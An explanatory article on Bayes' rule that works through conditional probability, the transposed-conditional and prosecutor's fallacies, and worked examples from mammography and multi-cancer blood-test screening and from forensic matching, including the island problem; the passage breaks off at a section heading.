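# Bayes' rule in forensic and diagnostic evidence: from likelihoods to the probability of each explanation

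## What does Bayes' rule say, and what goes into it?

Bayes' rule, or Bayes' theorem, is a formula for calculating how probable each of several explanations is, given a piece of evidence. It needs two inputs for each explanation: how probable the explanation was before the evidence was considered, and how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Doctors use the rule to interpret test results, and forensic scientists use it to interpret DNA profiles, bloodstains and fibres. In both fields, the available figures are usually for the probability of the evidence given an explanation, but people need the probability of the explanation given the evidence. For example, a laboratory can find out how often a test comes back positive among people who have a disease, but the doctor wants to know how probable the disease is in a patient who tested positive. Similarly, a geneticist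 can estimate how often someone who did not leave a bloodstain would match it by chance, but the court wants to know how probable it is that the matching defendant left it.

An explanation is a statement of what might have produced the evidence, such as "the patient has tuberculosis" or "someone other than the defendant left the blood". Statisticians call it a "hypothesis" and forensic scientists call it a "proposition". The evidence is the finding itself, such as the positive test or the match. An explanation's prior probability is its probability before anyone takes this evidence into account, and its posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the explanation were true. Everyday English treats "likelihood" and "probability" as synonyms, but in the technical sense a likelihood is always a probability of the evidence, not of the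 explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls this technical usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable.

### Can something that has already happened have a probability?

Some judges have concluded that percentages should not be used for questions such as whether a patient has a disease or a defendant left the blood, because the answer is already either yes or no. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), an English appeal about the cause of a fire at a recycling centre, Lord Justice Toulson accepted percentages for future events and for the average risks of smokers, but not for whether a past event had happened: "Either it has or it has not."

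Probability can describe uncertainty about past events as well as future ones. Suppose you toss a fair coin, it lands heads, and you cover it before looking. The outcome is settled, but your probability of heads is still 0.5. From examples like this, the statistician Ian Hunt and the High Court judge Sir Nicholas Mostyn conclude in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (2019) that the probability of a past event is a degree of belief, and a real probability. Mostyn had a stake in that conclusion because he had reasoned with such probabilities in his own judgments, but the example holds regardless of who gives it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter also uses a coin flip in Scientific American (2024) to explain that numerical probability applies both before the flip, when nobody can know the outcome, and afterwards, when it is a fact you don't yet know.

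On this reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, given the information they have. Somebody who peeked at the die would give the five a probability of 1, and neither of you would be mistaken. The past itself need not be random. As the physicist David MacKay stresses in *Bayesian Inference*, only one of the competing hypotheses is true, and the probabilities describe beliefs about which one it is. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti said that "probability does not exist". According to Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, he meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world.

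Toulson's objection, taken literally, would also forbid a doctor from saying that a patient has a 25 per cent chance of already having cancer. A more modest objection remains, because a coin's symmetry justifies the figure of 0.5 and a fire at a recycling centre has no such symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) replies that degrees of belief should rest on a conscientious assessment of the evidence, including frequencies where they exist and experience where they do not, and that a range can replace an exact number. This makes the figures less arbitrary, though still not as well justified as the coin's.

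### Conditional probability, and how people turn it round

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. The usual definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

US mortality figures for 2000, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrate this. Of the roughly 275 million Americans alive on 1 January, about 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died during the year. For an American picked at random, the probability of having died, given an age of 75 or more, is therefore 1.36 / 16.6, or 0.082. About 2.4 million Americans of all ages died that year, so the probability of having been 75 or older, given death, is 1.36 / 2.4, or 0.57. The second probability is about seven times the first because it divides the same 1.36 million people by everyone who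 died instead of by everyone aged 75 or older.

The error of the transposed conditional is reading the probability of the evidence given an explanation as the probability of the explanation given the evidence. The two can differ widely. If a fair die has landed on two, the result is certainly even, so P(even | two) = 1. But if the result is even, it may be a two, a four or a six, so P(two | even) = 1/3. Few people make this mistake with a die, but they do make it when the conditions are less familiar, as in the courtroom version that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

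### Deriving the rule

Write H for an explanation and E for the evidence. The definition of conditional probability gives two ways of writing the probability that both are true:

P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H | E)

P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H)

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal. Dividing both by P(E) leaves Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. In the American example, the prior probability of death was 2.4 / 275, the likelihood was 0.57 and the overall probability of being 75 or older was 16.6 / 275, which gives 0.082 again. It follows that transposing the conditional is harmless only if P(H) and P(E) are equal, or if the evidence is impossible under the explanation, in which case both conditionals are zero.

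The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theorem a "mathematical triviality", and it does follow by simple algebra from the definition of conditional probability. Anyone who accepts that definition must accept the equation, but the claim that people should revise their beliefs by it needs separate arguments.

In practice the awkward term is P(E). A doctor may know how often a rash accompanies measles and have no idea how often it occurs overall. The way round is to list explanations that are exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. The evidence then has to occur together with one of the listed explanations and no other, so its overall probability is the sum of the probabilities of those combinations. For explanations H₁, H₂ and so on up to Hₙ, the posterior of any one of them, Hᵢ, is

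P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(E | Hₙ)]

The posterior probability of each explanation is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the explanations. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace stated the rule in this form, for any number of causes, as the Sixth Principle of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). When the causes are equally probable beforehand, the priors cancel and the posteriors depend only on the likelihoods. Laplace's example is an urn with two balls, from which somebody draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. The probability of two white draws is 1/4 if one ball is white and the other black, and 1 if both are white. With equal priors, the posteriors are 1/5 and 4/5.

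### Three explanations for a fire

Priors are seldom equal. In an invented case, a workshop has burned down and the investigator has narrowed the cause to an electrical fault, a dropped cigarette or arson. From experience of similar fires, she gives these priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. She then finds traces of petrol on the floor. The probability of finding petrol is 0.02 if a fault started the fire, 0.10 if a cigarette did and 0.80 if it was arson. The probability is higher for a cigarette than for a fault because a dropped cigarette is more likely to start a fire where someone has spilled fuel.

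| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of petrol traces | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fault | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| Dropped cigarette | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.32 |
| Arson | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.51 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.079 | 1 (before rounding) |

Out of 1,000 such fires, electrical faults cause 700, of which 14 leave petrol traces. Cigarettes cause 250, of which 25 leave traces, and arsonists cause 50, of which 40 do. Arsonists therefore set 40 of the 79 fires that leave traces. Finding traces raises the probability of arson about tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.51, but the probability that nobody set the fire on purpose is still 0.49. Reading 0.80, the probability of traces given arson, as the probability of arson given traces would be the transposed conditional again. The likelihoods in the table do not add up to 1, and need not, because each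 assumes a different cause.

The posteriors can serve as priors for the next finding. Suppose the investigator now discovers a forced lock and judges its probability, given the petrol traces, to be 0.05 for a fault, 0.05 for a cigarette and 0.50 for arson. The same calculation raises the probability of arson from 0.51 to 0.91. "Prior" therefore means before a particular piece of evidence, not before all knowledge. The new likelihoods must take into account any evidence the investigator has already used, in this case the petrol traces.

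### The rule in odds

Odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of another. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance of winning and a 5/12 chance of losing. If one writes Bayes' rule out for two explanations and divides the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood under one explanation divided by the likelihood under the other. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, point out that only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters to the comparison, not their absolute size.

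In the workshop case, the prior odds of arson against an electrical fault are 0.05 / 0.70, or 1 to 14. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02, or 40, so the posterior odds are 40 to 14, about 2.9 to 1 in favour of arson. For arson against the dropped cigarette, the prior odds are 1 to 5 and the likelihood ratio is 8, so the posterior odds are 1.6 to 1. Both results agree with the table.

The posterior odds depend on the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence moves the odds. Here the posterior probability of arson is only 0.51, even with a likelihood ratio of 40, which sounds like near-proof. If the prior for arson had been 0.005, with the difference added to the prior for the electrical fault, the ratio would still be 40 but the posterior would be 0.09.

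Odds of r to 1 between two explanations convert into a probability of r / (1 + r) if the explanations are exclusive and exhaustive. Arson and an electrical fault are not exhaustive, because a cigarette could also have caused the fire. Applying the formula to their odds of 2.9 to 1 therefore gives arson a probability of 0.74, when the correct figure is 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats the ratio form as a comparison, which does not by itself supply the probability of either hypothesis. Calculating probabilities requires including every explanation. The products in the table are in the ratio 14 to 25 to 40, and dividing each of these numbers by their sum, 79, gives the posteriors.

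One could instead compare arson with "not arson", which together cover every possibility. The prior odds are then 1 to 19, the likelihood ratio is about 19.5, and the posterior is 0.51 as before. But the likelihood of petrol under "not arson" is an average of 0.02 and 0.10, weighted by the prior probabilities of a fault and a cigarette, so the likelihood ratio depends partly on the priors.

Mostyn encountered the problem of the dropped explanation in *Re D*, a case he tried in 2014 about whether a mother had turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen supply. The parties agreed on three possibilities: nobody had turned it off and a nurse was mistaken, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had turned it off deliberately. Counsel for the local authority wanted the judge to decide first whether anyone had turned it off, and only then who. Mostyn showed the flaw with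 illustrative figures, as he and Hunt recount. If the probability that someone turned it off is 0.55, and the odds in that case are 60 to 40 on the student nurse over the mother, then the probabilities are 0.45 for nobody, 0.33 for the student nurse and 0.22 for the mother. The most likely explanation is that nobody turned it off, but the staged method discards that explanation after the first step and gives the student nurse a probability of 0.60.

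### Where the rule comes from

Thomas Bayes was an English clergyman whose work on probability appeared only after his death, when his friend Richard Price sent it to the Royal Society in 1763. In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes tried to infer the unknown chance of an event from the number of times it had happened and failed to happen. In doing so, he proved how joint and conditional probabilities are related. Price reports that Bayes worded his definition of probability to avoid disputes over how people used the word for past and future facts. According to Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, Laplace's memoir was the first widely read treatment of such reasoning from effects to causes.

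Laplace and several contemporaries also applied probability to the law, but interest later lapsed. Modern use of Bayes' rule in medicine began with *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959), which is also where O'Connor and Sox (1991) begin their history in *Bayesian Reasoning in Medicine*. In law, John Kaplan in 1968 and Alan Cullison in 1969 used probability to model trial decisions, and in 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley published one of the first systematic accounts of how Bayes' rule could help a court weigh evidence.

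## How likely is a disease after a positive or a negative test?

A medical test is one of the simplest applications of Bayes' rule because there are only two explanations to compare: the patient has the disease or does not. Doctors often call the prior the "pre-test probability" and the posterior the "post-test probability", as Corazza, Lenti and Howdle do in *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* (2020). If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, the natural prior is the prevalence, the share of the relevant population that has the disease.

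The likelihoods come from the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The false positive rate, the share of people without the disease who test positive, is 1 minus the specificity.

The positive predictive value is the posterior probability that someone who tests positive has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the posterior probability that someone who tests negative does not. The US medicines regulator, the FDA, likewise describes sensitivity and specificity as probabilities of a correct result given the patient's condition, and predictive values as probabilities of the condition given the result. Mistaking sensitivity for the positive predictive value is the medical form of the transposed conditional.

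### The mammography exercise

A standard exercise concerns a woman who has a positive mammogram at a routine screening. In her age group, 1 per cent of women have breast cancer. The mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women without it. These are teaching figures, not measurements from a current screening programme. Bayes' rule gives

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 0.078

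If her mammogram had been negative, the calculation would be

P(cancer | negative) = (0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.904) = 0.002 / 0.897 = 0.002

Her probability of cancer is therefore about 7.8 per cent after a positive result and 0.2 per cent after a negative one. Many people, including many doctors, guess a much higher figure for the positive result. The reason it is so low is easier to see in counts of 1,000 women:

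| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative mammogram | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The mammogram finds 8 of the 10 cancers, but it also gives 95 false alarms, because women without cancer outnumber those with it 99 to 1. Only 8 of the 103 women with positive results have cancer. The sensitivity comes from reading down the "Cancer" column (8 out of 10), and the positive predictive value from reading across the top row (8 out of 103).

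The term "false positive rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of women without cancer who test positive, which here is 95 out of 990, or 9.6 per cent. The share of positive results that are false is much higher, at 95 out of 103, or 92 per cent.

A high negative predictive value can also mislead. Here it is 99.8 per cent, but 99 per cent of the women tested had no cancer.

### One result, two patients

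The odds form of the rule separates what the test contributes from what the doctor believed beforehand. A test with two possible results has two likelihood ratios:

Likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For the mammogram, the likelihood ratios are 0.80 / 0.096, or 8.3, for a positive result and 0.20 / 0.904, or 0.22, for a negative one. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.3, and a negative result divides them by about 4.5. The woman in the exercise started with odds of 1 to 99. After a positive result her odds are 8.3 to 99, or about 1 to 12, which is the same 7.8 per cent probability as before.

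Now suppose another woman has the same test, but her doctor put her probability of cancer at 10 per cent beforehand. (Estimating this probability for a real patient is hard.) Her prior odds are 1 to 9, and a positive result raises them to 8.3 to 9, a probability of 48 per cent. Out of 1,000 women like her, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, along with 86 of the 900 without cancer.

| Prior probability | After a positive result | After a negative result |
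|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 48% | 2.4% |

The two women got the same result from the same machine, but one is about six times as likely to have cancer as the other. A negative result would leave the second woman with a 2.4 per cent probability of cancer, still higher than the first woman's probability before any test. A laboratory therefore cannot print a single probability of disease that is right for every patient. It could print the likelihood ratio, provided the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all patients.

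### What current mammography figures give

In the United States, many clinics now screen with digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast from several X-rays. According to Medical Xpress (2023), radiologists called 83 of every 1,000 of these examinations abnormal, and 5.8 of those 83 led to a cancer diagnosis, so the positive predictive value was 7.0 per cent. Sensitivity was 87.4 per cent and specificity 92.2 per cent. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography* uses examinations from 2011 to 2018, so current practice may differ somewhat.

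If 5.8 cancers are 87.4 per cent of the total, there were about 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. With that prevalence and a false positive rate of 7.8 per cent, Bayes' rule also gives a posterior of 7.0 per cent. The teaching exercise has a higher prevalence and a less accurate test, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

Other programmes get different values. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with reading supported by AI. Sensitivity was 73.8 per cent without AI and 80.5 per cent with it, while specificity was equivalent in the two groups, at 98.5 per cent (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The prevalence has to be worked out from the missed cancers, which were found between screenings in 1.76 women per 1,000 in the usual group and 1.55 in the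 AI group (HealthDay, 2026). If 1.76 is the 26.2 per cent that the radiologists missed, the total was 6.7 per 1,000. The same calculation gives 7.9 for the AI group.

| | Cancers per 1,000 | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching exercise | 10 | 80% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| United States | 6.6 | 87.4% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Sweden, usual reading | 6.7 | 73.8% | 1.5% | 25% |
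| Sweden, with AI | 7.9 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 30% |

A positive mammogram meant cancer about four times as often in the Swedish trial as in the United States, even though the American radiologists caught a larger share of the cancers. Nearly all of the difference comes from the false positive rate, which was about 78 per 1,000 women in the United States and about 15 per 1,000 in the Swedish trial. The screening programme in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* falls in between. Radiologists there recalled 3.1 per cent of 22,673 women and found 115 cancers, or about 16 for every 100 women recalled.

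Women in Sweden were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with or without AI, so the two groups should have had nearly the same rate of cancer, but the table shows 6.7 per 1,000 in one and 7.9 in the other. Chance may explain part of the gap. However, the totals include only cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next screening, so a method that finds more cancers also raises the apparent prevalence. Sensitivity measured this way is a share of the diagnosed cancers, not of all cancers present.

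### Why a rare disease produces so many false alarms

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99 per cent, which is better than any of the mammography figures. If 100,000 people take it, the results depend on how common the disease is:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
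| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The number of true positives falls with the prevalence, but the number of false positives hardly changes once the disease is rare, because nearly everyone who takes the test is healthy. The test is equally accurate in every row. Its likelihood ratio for a positive result is 99, so true and false positives are equally common when the prior odds are 1 to 99, and most positive results are false when the disease is rarer than that.

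Better sensitivity would barely raise the predictive value in the last row, because a test that caught all ten cases would still produce 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the predictive value from 1 to 9 per cent. This is why developers of screening tests for healthy people put so much weight on specificity, and often accept a test that misses many cases to get it.

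The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests a person takes. Someone without cancer who is tested for 20 different cancers, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Most individual cancers are rare, so screening for each one separately would combine low priors with many chances of a false alarm. One alternative is a single test for many cancers at once. The prior is then the probability of having any of them, and there is only one false positive rate.

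### A blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a test made by the American company Grail, works in this way. It looks in a blood sample for fragments of DNA carrying chemical patterns typical of tumours, and it also predicts where in the body the cancer is. In the NHS-Galleri trial, which Grail funded, about 71,000 people in England aged 50 to 77 were due to have the test once a year for three years. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, give the combined results:

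| | Cancer diagnosis within 12 months | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 937 | 864 | 1,801 |
| Negative test | 2,114 | 193,231 | 195,345 |
| Total | 3,051 | 194,095 | 197,146 |

The totals count tests, so most participants appear more than once. Sensitivity was 937 / 3,051, or 30.7 per cent, and specificity was 99.55 per cent. Cancer followed 1.55 per cent of the tests, which serves as the prior. The rule then gives

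P(cancer | positive) = (0.0155 × 0.307) / (0.0155 × 0.307 + 0.9845 × 0.0045) = 0.00476 / 0.00919 = 0.52

This agrees with the published positive predictive value of 52.0 per cent. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* tells the general public that if 200 people have the test, two get a positive result, and one of those two has cancer.

Galleri missed more than two thirds of the cancers, but a positive result from it is much stronger evidence than a positive mammogram. Because false positives are so rare, a positive Galleri result has a likelihood ratio of 69, compared with 8.3 for the mammogram in the teaching exercise. A negative result is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.70, and lowers the probability of cancer only from 1.55 to 1.08 per cent. It is even weaker evidence against some cancers. The test was positive in only 4 of 157 cases of melanoma, so a negative result is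 almost no evidence against that disease. Neal and colleagues warn against treating a negative result as ruling out any particular cancer.

PATHFINDER 2, a North American study of the same test, had similar results. Neal and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 39.3 per cent, a specificity of 99.64 per cent and 5.4 detected cancers per 1,000 people. Dividing 5.4 by 0.393 gives a prevalence of about 13.7 per 1,000. Bayes' rule then gives a positive predictive value of 60.3 per cent, which matches the published figure.

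The English results also show that a test's sensitivity and specificity are not fixed. The positive predictive value fell from 58.0 per cent in the first year to 45.8 per cent in the third, mainly because sensitivity dropped from 37.2 to 26.7 per cent. The first round of testing had already removed some cancers from the group, but prevalence fell only from 1.60 to 1.54 per cent, which by itself would have lowered the predictive value to about 57 per cent. Neal and colleagues explain that the cancers present in the first round include those that have built up unnoticed, while those in later rounds may be less advanced or harder to detect.

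Age had a similar effect. The predictive value of a positive result was close to 50 per cent both for people in their fifties and for people in their seventies, even though older people get cancer more often. The test detected about four times as many cancers per 1,000 people in the older group, but the false positive rate was also about four times as high, at 0.76 per cent compared with 0.18 per cent. Applying the overall likelihood ratio of 69 to both groups would give the wrong answer for each.

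Some of the "false" positives may have been correct. The trial counted a positive result as false if no new cancer appeared in the national registry within 12 months. Of the 303 people with such results in the first year, 54 were diagnosed with cancer during the next two rounds, and in 44 of those cases the cancer was where the test had predicted. At the trial's average rate, only about 9 of the 303 would have been diagnosed in that time. The test had probably detected many of these cancers before doctors could find them. If so, more than 58 per cent of the positive results in the first year were correct.

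Finding a cancer helps only if earlier treatment changes what happens next, so even a perfectly accurate predictive value would not settle whether people should have the test. The trial's main aim was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at a late stage (stage III or IV) among 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, found no such reduction, with late-stage cancers in 706 people in the group that had the test and 688 in the group that did not. Stage IV cancers, the most advanced, were somewhat less common in the tested group, but stage III cancers were more common. Mogensen, in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*, reports that all ten FDA advisers who considered the test on 23 September 2026 agreed that it was safe, but they voted six to four that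 it was effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

### What a second test adds

After a positive screening result, doctors usually order another test. The posterior from the first test becomes the prior for the second. The woman in the mammography exercise now has a 7.8 per cent probability of cancer. Suppose she has a different test with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, and that the errors of the two tests are independent. Then, among women without cancer, a false alarm on the first test does not make one on the second more likely, and the same is true of misses among women with cancer.

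If the second test is also positive, her odds of having cancer go up by another factor of 8.3, from about 1 to 12 to about 0.7 to 1, or a probability of 41 per cent. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. The first test finds 80 of them, and the second is positive for 64 of those 80. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 test positive the first time and 91 of those test positive again. In total, 155 women have two positive results, and 64 of them have cancer.

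The second test is no more accurate than the first, but it is given to a group in which cancer is nearly eight times as common. A third independent positive result would raise the probability to 85 per cent. If the second test is negative instead, the probability falls to 1.8 per cent. This is slightly above the original 1 per cent because a positive result from this test is stronger evidence for cancer than a negative result is against it.

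You can multiply the ratios like this only if the tests' errors are independent. A harmless cyst that looks like a tumour on one X-ray will probably look like one on the next. A second test that always repeated the first one's mistakes would leave the probability at 7.8 per cent.

In the DETECT-A study, 10,006 women aged 65 to 75 with no symptoms took a blood test called CancerSEEK. *Liquid biopsy, multi-cancer early detection, and artificial intelligence* reports a positive predictive value of 19.4 per cent for the blood test alone and 40.6 per cent when doctors combined it with a PET-CT scan, which shows the structure and activity of the body's tissues. The odds of cancer therefore rose from 0.24 to 0.68, so a positive scan had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. This ratio already allows for any errors the scan shared with the blood test, because it comes from women who tested positive on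 both.

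## How likely is it that a matching suspect left the trace?

A forensic match resembles a positive medical test. Again there are two explanations, that the suspect left the trace or that somebody else did. If the suspect left it, he should match, so the likelihood is close to 1. If he did not, the likelihood is the random match probability, which is the probability that a person unrelated to the source would match by chance. This corresponds to the false positive rate of a medical test. Laboratory errors can also produce a false match, but the standard calculation leaves them out. The prior is harder to find than in medicine, where a doctor can start from the prevalence of the disease. A court has to estimate how many other people could have left the trace.

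### A blood match and two fallacies

Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5 per cent of people would match by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this example with a prior of 0.01 that the defendant left the blood:

P(source | match) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.01 / 0.0595 = 0.17

A prior of 0.01 would be right if the defendant were one of 100 people equally likely to have left the blood. The person who left it matches, and so do about 5 of the other 99. The defendant is therefore one of about 6 people who match, and nothing else distinguishes him from the others.

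The prosecutor's fallacy, also called the transposed conditional, is to argue that because only 5 per cent of people would match by chance, there is a 5 per cent probability that the defendant is not the source, and so a 95 per cent probability that he is. About 5 per cent of the 99 people who did not leave the blood match it, but these five people make up 83 per cent of the six who match.

People can also mistake the likelihood ratio, which is 20 here, for the posterior odds, which are only about 1 to 5. *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 report on DNA evidence, notes that the two are equal only if the prior probability is 1/2. The error can matter even when the match probability is very small. With a random match probability of 1 in 12 million and a prior probability of 1 in 6 million, the posterior probability is 0.67, while the fallacy gives 0.9999999.

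The defence attorney's fallacy errs in the other direction. Suppose the town has 10,000 inhabitants. Counsel argues that 500 of them would match, so the defendant is just one of 500 and the match is worthless. The probability is indeed 1 in 500 if every inhabitant was equally likely to have left the blood and there is no other evidence. If investigators had already narrowed the possible sources to 100 people, it would be 17 per cent, as before.

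Even if 1 in 500 is correct, the match still has value as evidence, because it raised the probability twentyfold, from 1 in 10,000. Two more findings of the same strength, independent of the match and of each other, would raise the probability to 44 per cent.

### The island problem

The defence attorney's calculation is correct when the match is the only evidence. Mortera and Dawid show this with the "island problem". Somebody commits a murder on an island cut off from the outside world and leaves a trace. The police arrest an islander at random and find that he matches the trace. There are N other people on the island, the random match probability is g, and there is no other evidence.

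Before the match, the suspect is no more or less likely to be the culprit than anyone else, so the prior odds are 1 to N. The match has a probability of 1 if he is the source and g if he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1/g. Multiplying the two gives

Posterior odds = (1/N) × (1/g) = 1/(Ng)

P(source | match) = 1 / (1 + Ng)

Ng is the expected number of other islanders who match. With 100 other islanders (N) and a random match probability of 0.004 (g), Ng is 0.4. The probability that the suspect left the trace is then 1 / (1 + 0.4), or 71 per cent. The prosecutor's fallacy would give 99.6 per cent.

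Mortera and Dawid also list some wrong answers that sound reasonable. One follows the reasoning of the Supreme Court of California in a 1968 appeal. The suspect's match shows that at least one islander has the profile, and on that basis alone the probability that more than one has it is 19 per cent. Allowing for the fact that the suspect may be only one of several matching islanders, this approach gives a 90 per cent probability that he is guilty. Another approach counts the culprit as a certain match, works out how many of the other 100 islanders are likely to match by chance, and averages the suspect's chance of being the culprit among those who match, which gives 82 per cent.

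Mortera and Dawid leave readers to find the mistakes. Neither calculation accounts for how the number of people with the profile affects the chance that a random arrest produces a match. That chance is three times as high on an island with three such people as on an island with one, so islands with several are overrepresented among the cases in which the arrested person matches. If the police made 101,000 random arrests on islands like this one, they would arrest 1,000 culprits, who all match, and 100,000 innocent people, of whom 400 match. The correct probability that a matching person is guilty is therefore 1,000 out of 1,400, or 71 per cent.

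The 82 per cent figure would be correct if the police had tested islanders one by one until somebody matched, and the court did not know how many they had tested. On average, such a search eliminates some innocent people before it reaches the suspect, so the match is slightly stronger evidence against him.

Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, use a larger island, with 1,000 other people and a partial DNA profile that 1 person in 100 shares. They also consider a profile shared by only 1 person in 10 million, on islands of very different sizes. The formula gives these results:

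| Other possible sources | Random match probability | Expected number of others who match | Probability that the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 250 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 60 million | 1 in 10 million | 6 | 14% |

With a likelihood ratio of 10 million, the suspect is almost certainly the source if the possible sources are the residents of a small island, but probably not if they are the residents of a country the size of Britain.

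The expected number of matches is an average. If it is 1, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody else matches and a 26 per cent chance that two or more others do. The formula assumes that the other people are unrelated to the suspect, which matters because a brother is much more likely than a stranger to share his profile.

Other evidence also multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. In one of Fenton and Neil's examples, eyewitness evidence placing the suspect at the scene has a likelihood ratio of 5. If this evidence is independent of the match, it raises the probability in the second row from 9 to 33 per cent.

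### When a match counts against the suspect's presence

With a single trace, a match always favours the explanation that the suspect left it, unless everyone would match. With two traces from two people, a match to one trace may not favour the explanation that the suspect left it. In an example from MacKay, two people have left blood at a crime scene. One stain is type O, which 60 per cent of the local population have, and the other is type AB, which 1 per cent have. A suspect has type O blood. A careless lawyer might claim that this match is evidence that he was there.

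If the suspect and one unknown person left the stains, the suspect accounts for the type O stain and the unknown person must be type AB, which has a probability of 0.01. If two unknown people left them, either could be type O and the other type AB, so the probability of one stain of each type is 2 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.012.

Likelihood ratio for a type O suspect = 0.01 / 0.012 = 0.83

Likelihood ratio for a type AB suspect = 0.60 / 0.012 = 50

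The stains are weak evidence against the type O suspect's presence, even though they are compatible with it. If the prior probability that he was there is 50 per cent, the stains lower it to 45 per cent. For a type AB suspect, they would raise it from 50 to 98 per cent.

MacKay derives a formula for the likelihood ratio that works for any number of stains. The ratio is the share of the stains that have the suspect's blood type, divided by the share of the population that has it. Half the stains are type O, compared with the 60 per cent expected if unknown people had left them, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The frequencies of the other blood types do not affect the ratio.

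Suppose instead that 99 per cent of people are type O and the rest are type AB. If finding one stain of each type were evidence that any suspect of either type was present, it would be evidence against everybody, which is absurd. In another of MacKay's examples, 90 people in a local population of 100 are type O and ten are type AB. Ten of the 100 have each left a stain, so before the stains are typed, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of having been there. If nine of the stains turn out to be type AB and one type O, the chance falls to 1 in 90 for each type O person and rises to 9 in 10 for each type AB person.

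The likelihood ratio also depends on exactly which explanations one compares. Suppose the AB stain is on a pillow and the O stain is on a sheet, and the suspect is type AB. Comparing "he left one of the two stains" with "he left neither" gives the ratio of 50. Comparing "he left the stain on the pillow" with "he left neither" gives 1 / 0.01, or 100. But before anyone tests the blood, he is only half as likely to have left the stain on the pillow as to have left either of the two. If his prior probability of having left one of them is 0.10, the calculations are

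(0.10 / 0.90) × 50 = 5.6

(0.05 / 0.90) × 100 = 5.6

The posterior odds are the same, because once the blood types are known, a type AB suspect who left a stain must have left the one on the pillow.

### Who left it, what they did and whether it was a crime

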